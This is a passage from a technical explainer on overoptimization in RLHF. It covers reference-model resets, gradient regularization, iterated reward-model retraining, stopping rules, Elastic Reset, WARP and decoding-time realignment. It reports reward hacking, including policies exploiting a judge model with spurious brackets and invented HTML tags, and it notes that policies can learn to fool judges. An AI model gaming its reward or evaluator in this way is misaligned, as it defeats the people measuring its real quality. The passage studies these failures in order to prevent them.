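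They also measured quality against divergence, using a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on the HH dialogue dataset at several values of β. GPT-4 rated responses to 150 provocative prompts from 1 to 10 on qualities such as coherence, helpfulness and harmlessness. Close to the initial model, fixed and updated references gave similar ratings. Farther away, the ratings fell with a fixed reference but reached a higher peak with an updated one. Lowering β with a fixed reference did not produce comparable ratings. Under the β/k equivalence, both methods should follow the same curve, so the difference is evidence that updates improved the tradeoff between quality and divergence, although the ratings came from one model and covered responses to only 150 prompts.

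Head-to-head comparisons on 500 prompts were less consistent. Across two datasets and three sizes of Pythia model, hard updates beat ordinary DPO in five of six comparisons, by 2 to 8 percentage points, and lost the sixth by 4. Soft updates won three and lost three. The standard error of each margin is about 4 points, so few of the individual differences are clearly larger than noise. The researchers chose τ and α using the smallest of the three models.

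The gains were larger with Llama 3. The table gives win rates for two 8-billion-parameter starting models: a base model fine-tuned on conversations and Meta's instruction-tuned model.

| Method | Base: AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | Base: Arena-Hard | Instruct: AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | Instruct: AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | Instruct: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.2% | 15.9% | 40.3% | 37.9% | 32.6% |
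| TR-DPO, soft | 27.3% | 21.3% | 43.5% | 46.8% | 34.7% |
| TR-DPO, hard | 27.7% | 20.2% | 42.8% | 47.2% | 32.4% |

On the instruction-tuned model, the gain without length correction is about three times the gain with it, which suggests that TR-DPO's answers were longer. The base model's 9-point improvement is stronger evidence of a benefit. IPO gained even more from soft updates there, rising from 14.4% to 29.5%, while KTO gained at most 2 points. The figures for the ordinary methods come from an earlier paper. The comparison also does not hold divergence equal, so a fixed reference with a smaller β might have closed some of the gap.

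### A direct test with gold reward

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested the equivalence in a setting where a gold reward model could measure the difference. This 8-billion-parameter model labeled about 278,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. They trained proxy reward models on those labels and then trained policies with Dr.GRPO, resetting the reference every 200 steps in some runs. For the Pythia models, they searched coefficients from 0.03 to 0.10 with a fixed reference and from 0.2 to 0.4 with resets.

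The gold model compared each policy's summaries with reference summaries from the dataset.

| Model | Fine-tuned starting model | DPO | TR-DPO | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO, reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 45.9% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 48.5% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 71.6% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

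Resets raised the win rate by 16 points for two of the models and 8 for a third. The smaller Pythia model with resets beat the larger one without them. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, which already had the highest win rate with a fixed reference, gained nothing.

For the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the researchers plotted gold reward against divergence from the initial model, and resets outperformed every fixed coefficient. They also compared a fixed reference at β = 0.06 with resets at β = 0.3. In theory, the two policies should match after five rounds, or 1,000 steps, since 0.3/5 = 0.06. The paper places the match one round later, at step 1,200. At that step, the proxy rewards were similar, roughly as the theory predicts, but the gold reward was much higher with resets, contrary to the theory.

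Ackermann and colleagues tested whether gradually weakening the penalty works as well as resetting the reference model. They kept the initial model as the reference and used β/i in round i, a schedule whose exact optimum is the same as with resets at the end of every round. This clearly improved on a constant β but did not match resets. They attribute the remaining difference to the position of the reference. After a reset, the penalty holds the policy near the good region it has just found, whereas the schedule keeps pulling it toward the initial model.

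### Do resets lead to flatter optima?

Ackermann and colleagues propose that long rounds steer the policy toward regions where the proxy reward is more accurate. They argue that training for many steps near an optimum tends to shrink the gradient and favor flat optima over sharp ones. At a flat optimum, small changes to the network's weights barely lower the expected proxy reward, while at a sharp one they lower it a lot.

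The argument then moves from weights to responses. If the optimum is flat, the policy rarely produces two similar responses with very different proxy rewards. Such pairs are a sign of error when true reward changes smoothly between similar responses. Suppose the true rewards of two close responses can differ by at most m, and the policy produces close pairs whose proxy rewards differ by more than K with probability P. If K is larger than m, the reward model's Bradley–Terry loss exceeds the best achievable loss by at least

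2(σ(K) − σ(m))² P.

With m = 0.5 and K = 3, a policy that produced such pairs 10% of the time would add at least 0.022 to the loss.

This bound shows that sharp differences imply errors, but not that flat regions are accurate. A reward model that overrates a whole family of similar responses equally would pass the test. The derivation from flat weights to similar responses also assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise, which text does not have. In mathematics, changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong, so true reward need not be smooth. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge these limits and warn that favoring flat regions could cause reward hacking if the proxy has flat errors.

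Their measurements fit the account. To measure flatness, they perturbed the weights in 32 random directions at several points in a run with resets and recorded the largest fall in proxy reward. They also checked how well the proxy predicted the gold model's labels on the policy's current responses. After each reset, the gradient norm rose while the reward climbed quickly. Once the reward leveled off, the gradient norm fell, the optimum became flatter and the proxy became more accurate on the policy's own responses. Longer intervals between resets gave a better trade-off between divergence and gold reward, but intervals of 400 steps took too much compute for regular use, so the researchers used 200.

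If a smaller gradient norm is what helps, training could aim for it directly. Explicit gradient regularization maximizes

J(π) − γ‖∇J(π)‖²,

where J is now the expected proxy reward with no KL penalty. Computing the gradient of the second term exactly would be expensive, so the algorithm approximates it in four steps:

1. Compute the ordinary gradient g of the loss on a batch of responses.
2. Move the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss, by ε times g.
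3. Compute a second gradient g′ at the new weights, using the same responses.
4. Restore the original weights and update them with g + γ(g′ − g)/ε.

When γ equals ε, as in the paper's mathematics experiments, the update is g′. The policy then learns from the gradient computed at a slightly worse version of itself, much as in sharpness-aware minimization, an older technique. Computing the second gradient raised the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is small compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the responses.

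Gradient regularization improved accuracy when a language model judged the answers. Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen policies on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, with a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that was given the correct answer. Without regularization, policies learned to exploit the judge with excess brackets and invented HTML tags. The 0.5-billion-parameter policy solved 20.7% of the test problems without regularization, 24.2% with a KL penalty and 41.0% with gradient regularization. For the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, the figures were 1.9%, 55.5% and 67.8%. The gradient norm rose as the hacking began, so it may be another warning sign. Ackermann and colleagues did not tune β for these problems, so gradient regularization's advantage over the KL penalty is less certain than its advantage over no regularization.

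Results in the paper's appendix count against flatness as the explanation for why resets help. On the summarization task with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, explicit gradient regularization had a best win rate of 58.4%, from a single training run, compared with 62.2% for a tuned, fixed KL penalty and 78.1% for resets. If the three figures are comparable, penalizing the gradient norm directly gave none of the advantage that resets had over the fixed penalty, so resets presumably did more than increase flatness.

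The form of the penalty may be part of the answer. These GRPO experiments put the KL term in the loss and estimate it with k3, TRL's standard estimator. As explained earlier, the k3 loss has a different optimum from the usual penalty, so the β/k equivalence fails even if every round converges. The two penalties nearly agree while the policy is close to the reference, so many rounds with a strong k3 penalty keep the policy near the path it would follow under the usual penalty, while a single run with a weak k3 penalty lets it move further from that path.

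In the three-response example, with the best β in each case, a k3 penalty reaches a true reward of 0.12 in one round, 0.14 in two and 0.18 in ten, while the usual penalty reaches 0.20 without resets. Resets may therefore be making up for a weakness in k3, and they might add little to a penalty placed in the reward. This would fit the small changes from DPO to TR-DPO in the same study, since DPO has no k3 term. Ackermann and colleagues attribute those small changes to DPO having no separate reward model, and so no sharp peaks in the reward for flatter optima to avoid. Repeating the GRPO runs with the penalty in the reward would help separate the two explanations.

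### Where resets made little difference

On a second dataset, AlpacaFarm, resetting the reference model did no better overall than a tuned KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen 2.5 on general instructions and stopped each run early based on its win rate during training. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preference labels and compared the final responses with reference answers.

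| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned starting model | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| GRPO, no regularization | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| GRPO, KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| GRPO, KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| GRPO, gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

They repeated the pipeline twice more for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, starting with new fine-tuning and a new reward model. Across the three runs, the average win rate was 30.4% with a fixed reference, 30.6% with resets and 32.6% with gradient regularization. Resets had a lower win rate than the fixed reference in two runs and a higher one, by 4 points, in the third. The third run had the most accurate reward model, so a defense against reward errors should have mattered least there.

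The length of training may explain some of the contrast with summarization. The 0.5- and 3-billion-parameter runs lasted at most 500 steps, enough for only two resets at the usual interval of 200 steps, and according to the paper, resets need long rounds to work. Early stopping would also have removed much of the overoptimization that resets might otherwise have prevented. The hyperparameter search at 3 billion parameters was small, with two coefficients for the fixed reference, three for resets and one setting for gradient regularization.

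TR-DPO has had similarly uneven results. It changed DPO's win rate on summaries by less than 2 points in every model that Ackermann and colleagues tried, while Gorbatovski and colleagues reported a 9-point gain for the Llama 3 base model on AlpacaEval 2. The two studies differ in models, data, update intervals and judges, so it's unclear what caused the gap. A gain from resets on one task may not carry over to another.

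### Retraining the reward model between rounds

A reset is also a natural time to collect new preferences. Iterated RLHF has people or a gold model label responses from the latest policy, retrains the reward model on those labels and then trains the policy again. The equivalence with β/k no longer applies, because the reward changes. If the first round uses reward r₁, the second uses r₂ and the policy carries on from where it stopped, the exact result is proportional to

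ρ exp((r₁ + r₂)/β).

The first reward model's errors stay in the sum until a later reward model outweighs them. Restarting from ρ with only r₂ discards those errors, but also everything the policy has learned.

In theory, a second round with an accurate reward can undo much of the damage from the first. In the three-response example, the policy has a true reward of −1.29 after a round at β = 1/3. Another round at β = 1, using the true reward instead of the proxy, would raise this to 0.43. In practice, a policy that has nearly stopped writing good responses would sample few for training to reinforce.

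*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested several versions of this process with a 410-million-parameter Pythia policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In each of four rounds, the latest policy generated pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, the gold model labeled them, and a new 70-million-parameter proxy was trained on the labels. PPO then trained the policy for 6,000 steps at β = 0.0001, a penalty weak enough to allow substantial overoptimization. Most configurations used eight random seeds.

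When each round restarted from the supervised fine-tuned model, gold reward at a given KL divergence rose from round to round. In the first round, gold reward became negative beyond about 200 nats. In the fourth, it stayed positive even at high divergence, although some overoptimization remained. Most of the gain came in the first three rounds. Training the reward model on the data from all rounds worked better than using only the latest data or a sample of constant size, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats. Averaging several small reward models brought no comparable benefit. Fresh labels thus improved the trade-off between gold reward and KL divergence, as Gao and colleagues' scaling law had suggested.

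Wolf and colleagues also compared three starting points for each round:

- the supervised fine-tuned model
- the latest policy
- a blend of the latest policy's weights and the weights from which its own round had started

The supervised model was the most robust choice. Policies that continued from the latest policy accumulated divergence, overoptimized again in the second round and did not recover, with average gold reward at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Blending improved results steadily but did not catch up with the supervised model within four rounds, and the runs that had overoptimized most did not recover. It did better with a larger reward model.

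These results do not rule out carrying a policy forward. Every round ran for its full length, so a continuing policy often began the next round already overoptimized. Continuing might have done better if each round had stopped near its peak gold reward. Wolf and colleagues also stress early stopping for any method that doesn't restart from the supervised model. Restarting is safer when nobody knows whether the last round overoptimized the policy, but it limits the potential gains from longer optimization.

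### Losing the bound on total drift

A penalty with a fixed reference limits how far the policy can go. If a policy does at least as well as the initial model on the penalized objective, then

KL(π, ρ) ≤ (gain in proxy reward)/β.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the policy's KL divergence from the reference model cannot exceed 10 nats, however long training lasts. After a reset, this bound applies only to the divergence from the new reference model.

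The sum of the measured divergences can understate how far the policy has moved from the initial model, because each round measures divergence from a different reference. The bound applies in every round, so the sum cannot exceed the total gain in proxy reward divided by β, even after hundreds of resets. In the table of repeated rounds at β = 1, the four measured divergences sum to 1.42 nats, while the final policy is 6.55 nats from the initial model. With enough rounds, the policy would put all its probability on the response with the highest proxy reward, just as it would without a penalty.

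Tracking divergence from the initial model requires keeping a copy of that model and scoring some responses with it. A run that resets the reference model also needs some other way to stop. Elastic Reset, for example, periodically pulls the policy itself back. DeepSeek used preference-based rewards for only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second reinforcement learning stage of *DeepSeek-R1*, because it had found that longer training on those rewards could lead to reward hacking.

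## Stopping early and pulling the trained policy back

Developers can also limit overoptimization without changing β or the reference model. The simplest way is to stop training before gold reward falls, which requires some sign that the fall is coming or has just begun. Other methods let the policy overoptimize, then move its weights or outputs partway back toward those of the initial model.

### What can trigger a stop

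Developers watch the proxy reward and KL divergence curves most. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that neither curve shows when quality is falling, and that developers often run a separate evaluation only on the final checkpoint, if at all. Each of the usual stopping rules has drawbacks and can fail in its own way.

| Stop when | What it requires | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence reaches a budget | Log-probabilities from the initial model | The right budget depends on the reward model, and the run itself does not reveal it |
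| A held-out reward model's score falls | Preference data kept out of training | Both reward models may share an error |
| Ratings from people or a judge model fall | New ratings for each checkpoint | Ratings are noisy, and a policy can learn to fool a judge |
| An ensemble of reward models agrees less | Several reward models | Every member may overrate the same response |

A KL budget also treats every direction of change alike. Dai and colleagues found that divergence only loosely tracks where a reward model is accurate, so a safe budget must be small enough to keep the policy inside the accurate region in every direction, even if the policy could have gone much further in some. A budget for proxy reward may transfer better between optimizers. Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL divergence and found that PPO and best-of-n sampling looked much more alike.

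A held-out reward model trained on a separate half of the preference data, as in the *SuperHF* experiments, detects errors that come from chance patterns in the other half, but not biases that all the labelers share, such as a preference for long answers.

The PPO scaling law gives an idea of how precise a stopping rule needs to be. Without a penalty, Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so its square root d grew in proportion to the steps. If a run stops at x times the best step, the formula R = d(a − b log d) implies that it keeps a fraction

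x(1 − log x)

of the peak gold reward, whatever the values of a and b. Stopping 20% too early or 20% too late costs about 2%. Stopping at half the best step costs 15%, and stopping at twice the best step costs 39%.

When the peak is flat, stopping a little late does little harm, but the peak is also hard to detect. Suppose training raises the win rate by 30 percentage points at its peak. The run has to overshoot by about half before the win rate drops by three points, which is one standard error on 256 prompts. Developers therefore need to save checkpoints and go back to an earlier one. Choosing the highest-scoring checkpoint also biases its score upward. If ten equally good checkpoints each have an independent error of three points, the best score will be about 4.6 points too high on average, so the chosen checkpoint needs a fresh evaluation.

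### Tests of stopping rules

*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used a simulated shared computing cluster to test a rule that ends a run after two consecutive declines in its evaluation score and keeps the best checkpoint. In 60% of the simulated RLHF runs, the evaluation score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell, while in the other 40% it kept improving.

The rule stopped 99.3% of the runs that were going to decline and 1.5% of the healthy ones. A rule based on training loss leveling off stopped only 38.3% of the declining runs and 24.7% of the healthy ones, because the loss flattened at about the same point in both. Stopping at the halfway point caught every declining run but ended 64.5% of the healthy ones. Evaluating after every 5% of training saved 24% of the planned compute, while evaluating after every 30% saved less than 1%.

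These figures depend on the curves the researchers put into the simulator. A healthy run that has leveled off would be a harder case. If only independent noise moves its score, ten evaluations will include two consecutive declines 77% of the time. Stopping such a run early does little harm, but the declines would be poor evidence of reward hacking.

A decline in true reward can also reverse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studied methods that sample many responses and choose among them by proxy reward. In some cases, true reward fell or stayed flat as the number of samples grew, then rose suddenly, a pattern the paper calls "reward grokking". If the same thing can happen during training, a rule that stops at the first decline would sometimes miss a better policy later in the run.

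Evidence from real training runs is scarcer. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used a reward-hacking detector to decide when to stop training a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Stopping early substantially raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, and also beat a run with a KL penalty. According to the paper, the penalty left the policy too little room to improve. But a KL coefficient set too high would have the same effect, so the result doesn't show that stopping early beats a well-tuned penalty.

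### A stopping rule with a guarantee

None of these rules guarantees that true reward was still rising when the run stopped. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derive a stopping rule that does guarantee this, provided the developer knows how wrong the proxy can be.

They describe a policy by its occupancy measure, a list of how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. For a language model answering one prompt, this is the list of response probabilities. The possible lists form a shape with flat sides, and expected reward is a linear function on that shape. With three possible responses, the shape is a triangle with one response at each corner. The proxy and the true reward each have a direction of steepest increase within the triangle, and the angle between these directions measures the proxy's error.

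Suppose a policy starts with equal probabilities for three responses whose proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 3. Steepest ascent first moves straight in the proxy's direction. If the angle between proxy and true reward is below 90°, true reward must rise too. The path reaches an edge of the triangle of possible policies when the three probabilities are 0%, 25% and 75%. It then turns by 49° and follows the edge toward the third response. After the turn, true reward can fall while proxy reward keeps rising.

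The stopping rule follows from adding angles. If the path makes an angle φ with the proxy's direction, and the true reward's direction is at most θ from the proxy's, then the path is at most φ + θ from the true reward's direction. True reward is sure not to fall while this sum is at most 90°. The rule can be written using quantities that the developer can measure:

(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) ≥ sin θ × (length of the proxy's reward vector).

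Training stops when this condition fails. Under steepest ascent, its left side only decreases, so no later step would satisfy it. The resulting policy has the highest guaranteed true reward of any policy on the training path.

In the example, the rule continues past the turn at the edge only if θ is at most 41°. True rewards of 0, 3 and 2 make an angle of 60° with the proxy. True reward then rises from 1.67 to 2.25 at the edge before falling to 2, so a rule with θ = 60° stops where true reward is highest. If the true rewards are instead 0, 2 and 3, the same rule still stops at the edge, where true reward is 2.75, although continuing would raise it to 3.

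Karwowski and colleagues varied the proxy in small simulated environments, such as grids and random networks of up to 512 states, to produce 30,400 data points. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the cases. The stopping rule prevented every such fall, but its caution lost an average of between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

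The guarantee also disappears if θ is set too small. In the first example, a developer who believed that the angle was at most 40° would have trained past the turn and lost reward. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the amount of preference data or from expert judgments, but this is difficult for language models because the angle gives rare and common responses equal weight. In the earlier example, where the proxy overrates a response that the reference model writes once in a thousand samples, the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of 0.87 under the reference model. The angle between them is 142°, however, so no useful bound holds, and the rule, applied with the correct angle, would never let training begin.

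### Where stopping and a KL penalty differ

In the simplified model of training described earlier, an unpenalized run passes through the same policies that penalized runs reach at different values of β. Other optimizers pass through different policies, and the difference can be large.

In the three-response example, the penalized optimum at 0.21 nats has a proxy reward of 0.37 and a true reward of 0.20. Plain gradient ascent on the unnormalized log-probabilities, with exact gradients and no penalty, reaches 0.21 nats with a lower proxy reward, 0.34, but a higher true reward, 0.33. At 1.20 nats, its true reward is 0.75, compared with −0.04 for the penalized optimum. The unpenalized policy later gives nearly all its probability to the good response B before shifting that probability to the overrated response C.

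The run does so well because gradient ascent is slow to reinforce rare responses such as C. If C were as good as the proxy indicates, this slowness would be a disadvantage. At 1.20 nats, gradient ascent would reach a true reward of about 0.75, compared with 0.95 for the penalized optimum.

Sampling further slows the learning of rare responses. If the policy's probability of producing C stayed at 0.1%, a run that drew 1,000 responses to this prompt would have a 37% chance of never sampling C. A penalized run that trains for much longer at the same divergence has more chances to sample C and reinforce it.

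Gao and colleagues' result partly fits this picture, because the penalty raised proxy reward at a given divergence but left gold reward about the same. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that if penalized training earns more proxy reward, it must have produced a different policy. Two policies with equal average gold reward can still behave differently on new prompts, so stopping early and using a penalty aren't interchangeable just because they match on one gold reward curve.

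The penalty also takes more computation than a stopping rule. It requires log-probabilities from the reference model for every batch, while a stopping rule needs them only when it measures the divergence, or not at all if it uses ratings.

### Elastic Reset

Stopping discards whatever the policy might still have learned. Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset*, instead pull the policy back and let it continue. Whereas a reference reset moves the reference to the policy, Elastic Reset moves the policy itself:

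1. Start a moving average of the policy's weights at the initial model.
2. After each update, set the average to 0.995 × average + 0.005 × policy.
3. Every n updates, replace the policy with the average.
4. Set the average back to the initial model and continue training.

The value model keeps its weights at each reset, which helps the policy recover quickly. The method can run with or without a KL penalty.

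The clearest test was a translation task in which one model translated French into English and another translated that English into German. Training used only French and German text, so the intermediate English could degrade without affecting the reward. The researchers measured both translations with BLEU, a score for overlap with a human translation, and averaged the scores over five seeds. The moving average used a decay of 0.99 in this task.

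| Method | German (optimized) | English (not optimized) |
|---|---|---|
| English model frozen | 30.8 | 36.3 |
| No restraint beyond an entropy term | 33.2 | 29.6 |
| KL penalty | 33.2 | 30.8 |
| Continued training on French–English pairs | 32.2 | 35.2 |
| Elastic Reset | 32.9 | 36.3 |

Elastic Reset lost 0.3 points on the German score and kept its English as good as the frozen model's. It also had the best English score at every German score it reached, so on this task it improved the tradeoff between the two scores beyond what a different stopping point would give.

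The other two experiments compared Elastic Reset with PPO using an adaptive KL coefficient. When GPT-2 was trained to write positive movie reviews, the final sentiment scores were close, at 0.611 for Elastic Reset and 0.596 for PPO, with standard errors near 0.02. Elastic Reset had a clearer advantage in the curves of reward against drift, and even without a KL penalty it matched PPO's best curve.

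The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to answer technical questions. Elastic Reset raised reward by 0.96 and PPO by 0.81, averaged over three reward models. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, PPO cut the share that the model solved on the first try from 11.0% to 7.8%, a loss of about five problems, while Elastic Reset left it at 11.0%.

Noukhovitch and colleagues had no gold reward model for the last two tasks. The three reward models in the LLaMA experiment differed only in their random seeds, so they could easily share errors. The coding result is better evidence that Elastic Reset reduces forgetting than that it reduces overoptimization.

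It is also unclear how far each reset pulls the policy back. In the LLaMA run, resets came every 260 epochs, or about 43,000 updates. If the average changes after every update, as the paper describes, it trails the policy by only about 200 updates and retains almost nothing of the initial model, so a reset would mostly smooth out recent noise in the weights. If the average changes once per epoch, the initial model still makes up 27% of it after 260 epochs, and a reset would pull the policy back substantially. Leaving out the fourth step changed the results in the movie-review experiment, although that step should hardly matter if the average changes after every update. Anyone reproducing the method should therefore check how often the code updates the average.

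### WARP

Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, combine a moving reference with two ways of averaging weights. Each iteration has three stages.

In the first, the KL penalty measures divergence from a moving average of the policy, which moves 1% of the way toward the policy's current weights at each step. The reference therefore trails the policy by about 100 steps. If the policy always had time to reach its optimum relative to this reference, 9,000 steps would have about the same effect as resetting the reference 90 times. A coefficient of 0.1 would then limit total drift no more than a coefficient of about 0.001 would with a fixed reference.

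The second stage merges policies from separate runs that saw the prompts in different orders. Write δ₁ and δ₂ for the changes that two runs made to the initial weights, and Ω for the angle between them. Spherical interpolation halfway between the runs gives

initial weights + [sin(Ω/2)/sin Ω] (δ₁ + δ₂).

In these experiments the angle Ω was close to 90°, so the factor was about 0.71. Ordinary averaging would use 0.5, making the combined change about 30% shorter than either original. Spherical interpolation keeps the full length, and it reached higher proxy reward at a slightly higher divergence.

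The last stage moves the merged policy back toward the initial model:

new weights = (1 − η) × initial weights + η × merged weights.

Varying η from 0 to 1 produces a continuous range of policies without further training. The policy at η = 0.3 becomes the starting point for the next iteration. Reducing η lowers KL divergence by a larger fraction than reward, which is expected for small changes to the weights because divergence grows with the square of the change and reward grows in proportion to it. Better evidence for interpolation is that the interpolated policies had higher reward than the original training runs at the same divergence.

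Ramé and colleagues tested WARP on Gemma 7B. With a fixed reference, β = 0.1 held proxy reward at about −0.62. With β = 0.01, the fixed reference matched the moving one at low KL divergence, but reward leveled off at −0.46. Without any penalty, divergence reached 200 nats within 1,000 steps. The moving reference gave a better tradeoff between reward and divergence, and merging up to five policies improved it further. Each new iteration also helped, though by less each time.

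All of these curves use the same reward model that training optimized. The researchers chose the largest one available, so they had no stronger model to use as a gold standard, and they acknowledge that it is accurate only near the initial model. A higher curve could therefore partly reflect overoptimization.

Side-by-side comparisons with other models provide an outside check. A score of zero means raters had no preference, and 0.5 corresponds to "slightly better" on every prompt.

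| Policy | Against Mistral 7B v2 | Against Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B 1.1 (public release) | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Moving reference only | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| WARP, 1 iteration | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| WARP, 3 iterations | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| WARP, 5 iterations | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The gains after the first stage are good evidence that merging and interpolation improved real quality. The moving reference by itself did no better than the public release. But three iterations with two runs each take 46,000 training steps, about five times as many as the single run with a moving reference. The comparison doesn't show how well that run could have done with the same compute.

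Other work supports the interpolation step. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) compared averaging the trained and initial weights against training with KL coefficients of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. A larger penalty reduced forgetting somewhat, but averaging kept much more of the model's earlier ability for the same gain in reward. The newer *EMA Policy Gradient* used a moving reference and improved on GRPO in mathematical reasoning. It also changed the KL estimator, so the moving reference may not explain all of the improvement. Because mathematics answers are easy to check, the result also gives little evidence about how the method would work with a flawed reward model.

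### Choosing the strength after training

A developer who has trained one policy can approximate the policies that other values of β would have produced. Suppose training reached the exact optimum for β, so that q(y) is proportional to ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β). Then (q(y)/ρ(y))^λ is proportional to exp(λr(y)/β), and the optimum for the coefficient β/λ is proportional to

ρ(y) (q(y)/ρ(y))^λ.

The reward no longer appears, so the two models' probabilities are enough. Setting λ = 0 gives the reference model, λ = 1 gives the trained policy, and larger values extrapolate beyond it. From a policy trained at β = 1 in the three-response example, λ = 1.25 gives the β = 0.8 policy and λ = 2 gives the overoptimized β = 0.5 policy. A developer who had trained at β = 0.5 could recover the β = 0.8 policy with λ = 0.625, raising true reward from −0.04 to 0.20. No λ would give more than 0.20, because all these policies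 lie on the same curve.

Normalizing over every possible response is impossible for text. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, apply the formula to one token at a time. Their method, DeRa, adds up

λ × (trained policy's logits) + (1 − λ) × (reference model's logits)

and converts the result to probabilities, where logits are the raw scores for each possible next token. ε-DPO uses the same approximation during training.

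The token-level version is not exact, because it ignores how much a different λ would improve later tokens. Suppose the reference model starts a response with X or Y with equal probability. After X, it is equally likely to write an ending with reward 2 or reward 0, while Y always has reward 1. The true optimum at β = 0.5 starts with X 79% of the time. DeRa approximates it by applying λ = 2 to the optimum at β = 1, but starts with X only 70% of the time, because mixing the first token's logits ignores the better endings that would follow X.

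Even so, DeRa approximated retrained models well. Liu and colleagues trained a T5 model to summarize Reddit posts at β = 0.1, then compared DeRa with models retrained at coefficients from 0.2 down to 0.01. A PaLM 2 model judged summaries of 1,000 posts. The two approaches generally had similar win rates, even where DeRa extrapolated, and both did better with a weaker penalty than 0.1.

Very large values of λ caused damage much like that from overoptimization. A model trained to rewrite arguments without inventing content performed well at λ = 2, but at λ = 5 it copied the arguments word for word and lost coherence.

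DeRa doubles decoding time and memory because both models must process every token. Liu and colleagues suggest using it to find a good coefficient and then retraining only at that value. Mixing the two models' weights instead of their logits avoids the extra time and memory but gave worse results.

### Distilling the mixture into one model

*Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to avoid the extra computation at decoding time by training a single model to imitate the mixture. The reference was a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model, and the trained policy was DeepScaleR, a version of that model given 3,800 GPU-hours of further reinforcement learning. Training the single model to imitate their mixture took 200 steps with a batch size of 16.

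| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | Reduction in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 30.0% | 19.6% | 80.2% | – |
| DeepScaleR | 37.5% | 30.4% | 85.2% | 34% |
| Mixture, λ = 0.5 | 38.3% | 28.8% | 83.7% | 17% |
| Mixture, λ = 1.5 | 41.3% | 30.8% | 85.2% | 37% |
| Mixture, λ = 5 | 31.3% | 27.5% | 84.0% | 48% |
| Mixture, λ = 10 | 29.6% | 25.0% | 81.6% | 51% |

Accuracy peaked at a λ slightly above 1 and then fell, while responses kept getting shorter. The lead at λ = 1.5 is only nine correct answers out of 240 (99 versus 90, or 41.3% versus 37.5%), since AIME has 30 problems a year and each was attempted eight times. Repeating the procedure with the distilled model in place of DeepScaleR shortened responses further, but by the second repetition accuracy on AIME 2024 had dropped to 14.6%.

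To let users adjust λ themselves, Zhu and colleagues add a copy of the model's bottom layer and train only that copy. Each input passes through both the original layer and the copy, the remaining layers process both versions, and the model mixes the two sets of logits at the end. This needs only one model, but it still uses more memory and slows generation.

They also tested DeRa on four models after DPO, using three chatbot benchmarks. The table gives the scores on two of them.

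| Model | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length: DPO | DeRa, λ = 2 | Arena-Hard: DPO | DeRa, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 8.4% | 4.5% | 15.6% | 9.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.4% | 4.5% | 11.6% | 19.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.2% | 36.5% | 45.5% | 58.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.2% | 28.6% | 26.2% | 36.3% |

On the two larger models, doubling λ improved every score in the table by at least 8 points, which suggests that the DPO runs had stopped well short of their best strength. The results for the smaller models are mixed. They are also less reliable, because the paper prints identical AlpacaEval figures for both, and one pair may be a copying error.

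Single-turn benchmarks can also miss the harm from a high λ. With the added layer, raising λ from 1 to 2 on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model increased its AlpacaEval score from 25.7% to 31.0%, but its second-turn score on MT-Bench, the third benchmark, fell from 6.70 to 5.58 out of 10.

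## Reinforcement learning without a reference penalty

Many recent recipes for reasoning models and agents set β to zero and keep no reference model during training. Most compute the reward with a program that checks, for example, whether an answer matches the known solution or whether code passes its tests. Such rewards are harder to exploit than learned ones, but the check can still be wrong, and then the penalty may matter again.

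### Why developers drop the penalty

The main reason for penalizing a policy's distance from the initial model is that a learned reward model becomes less reliable as that distance grows. A program that compares a final answer with the correct one works equally well at any distance, so this reason does not apply when such a program provides the reward.

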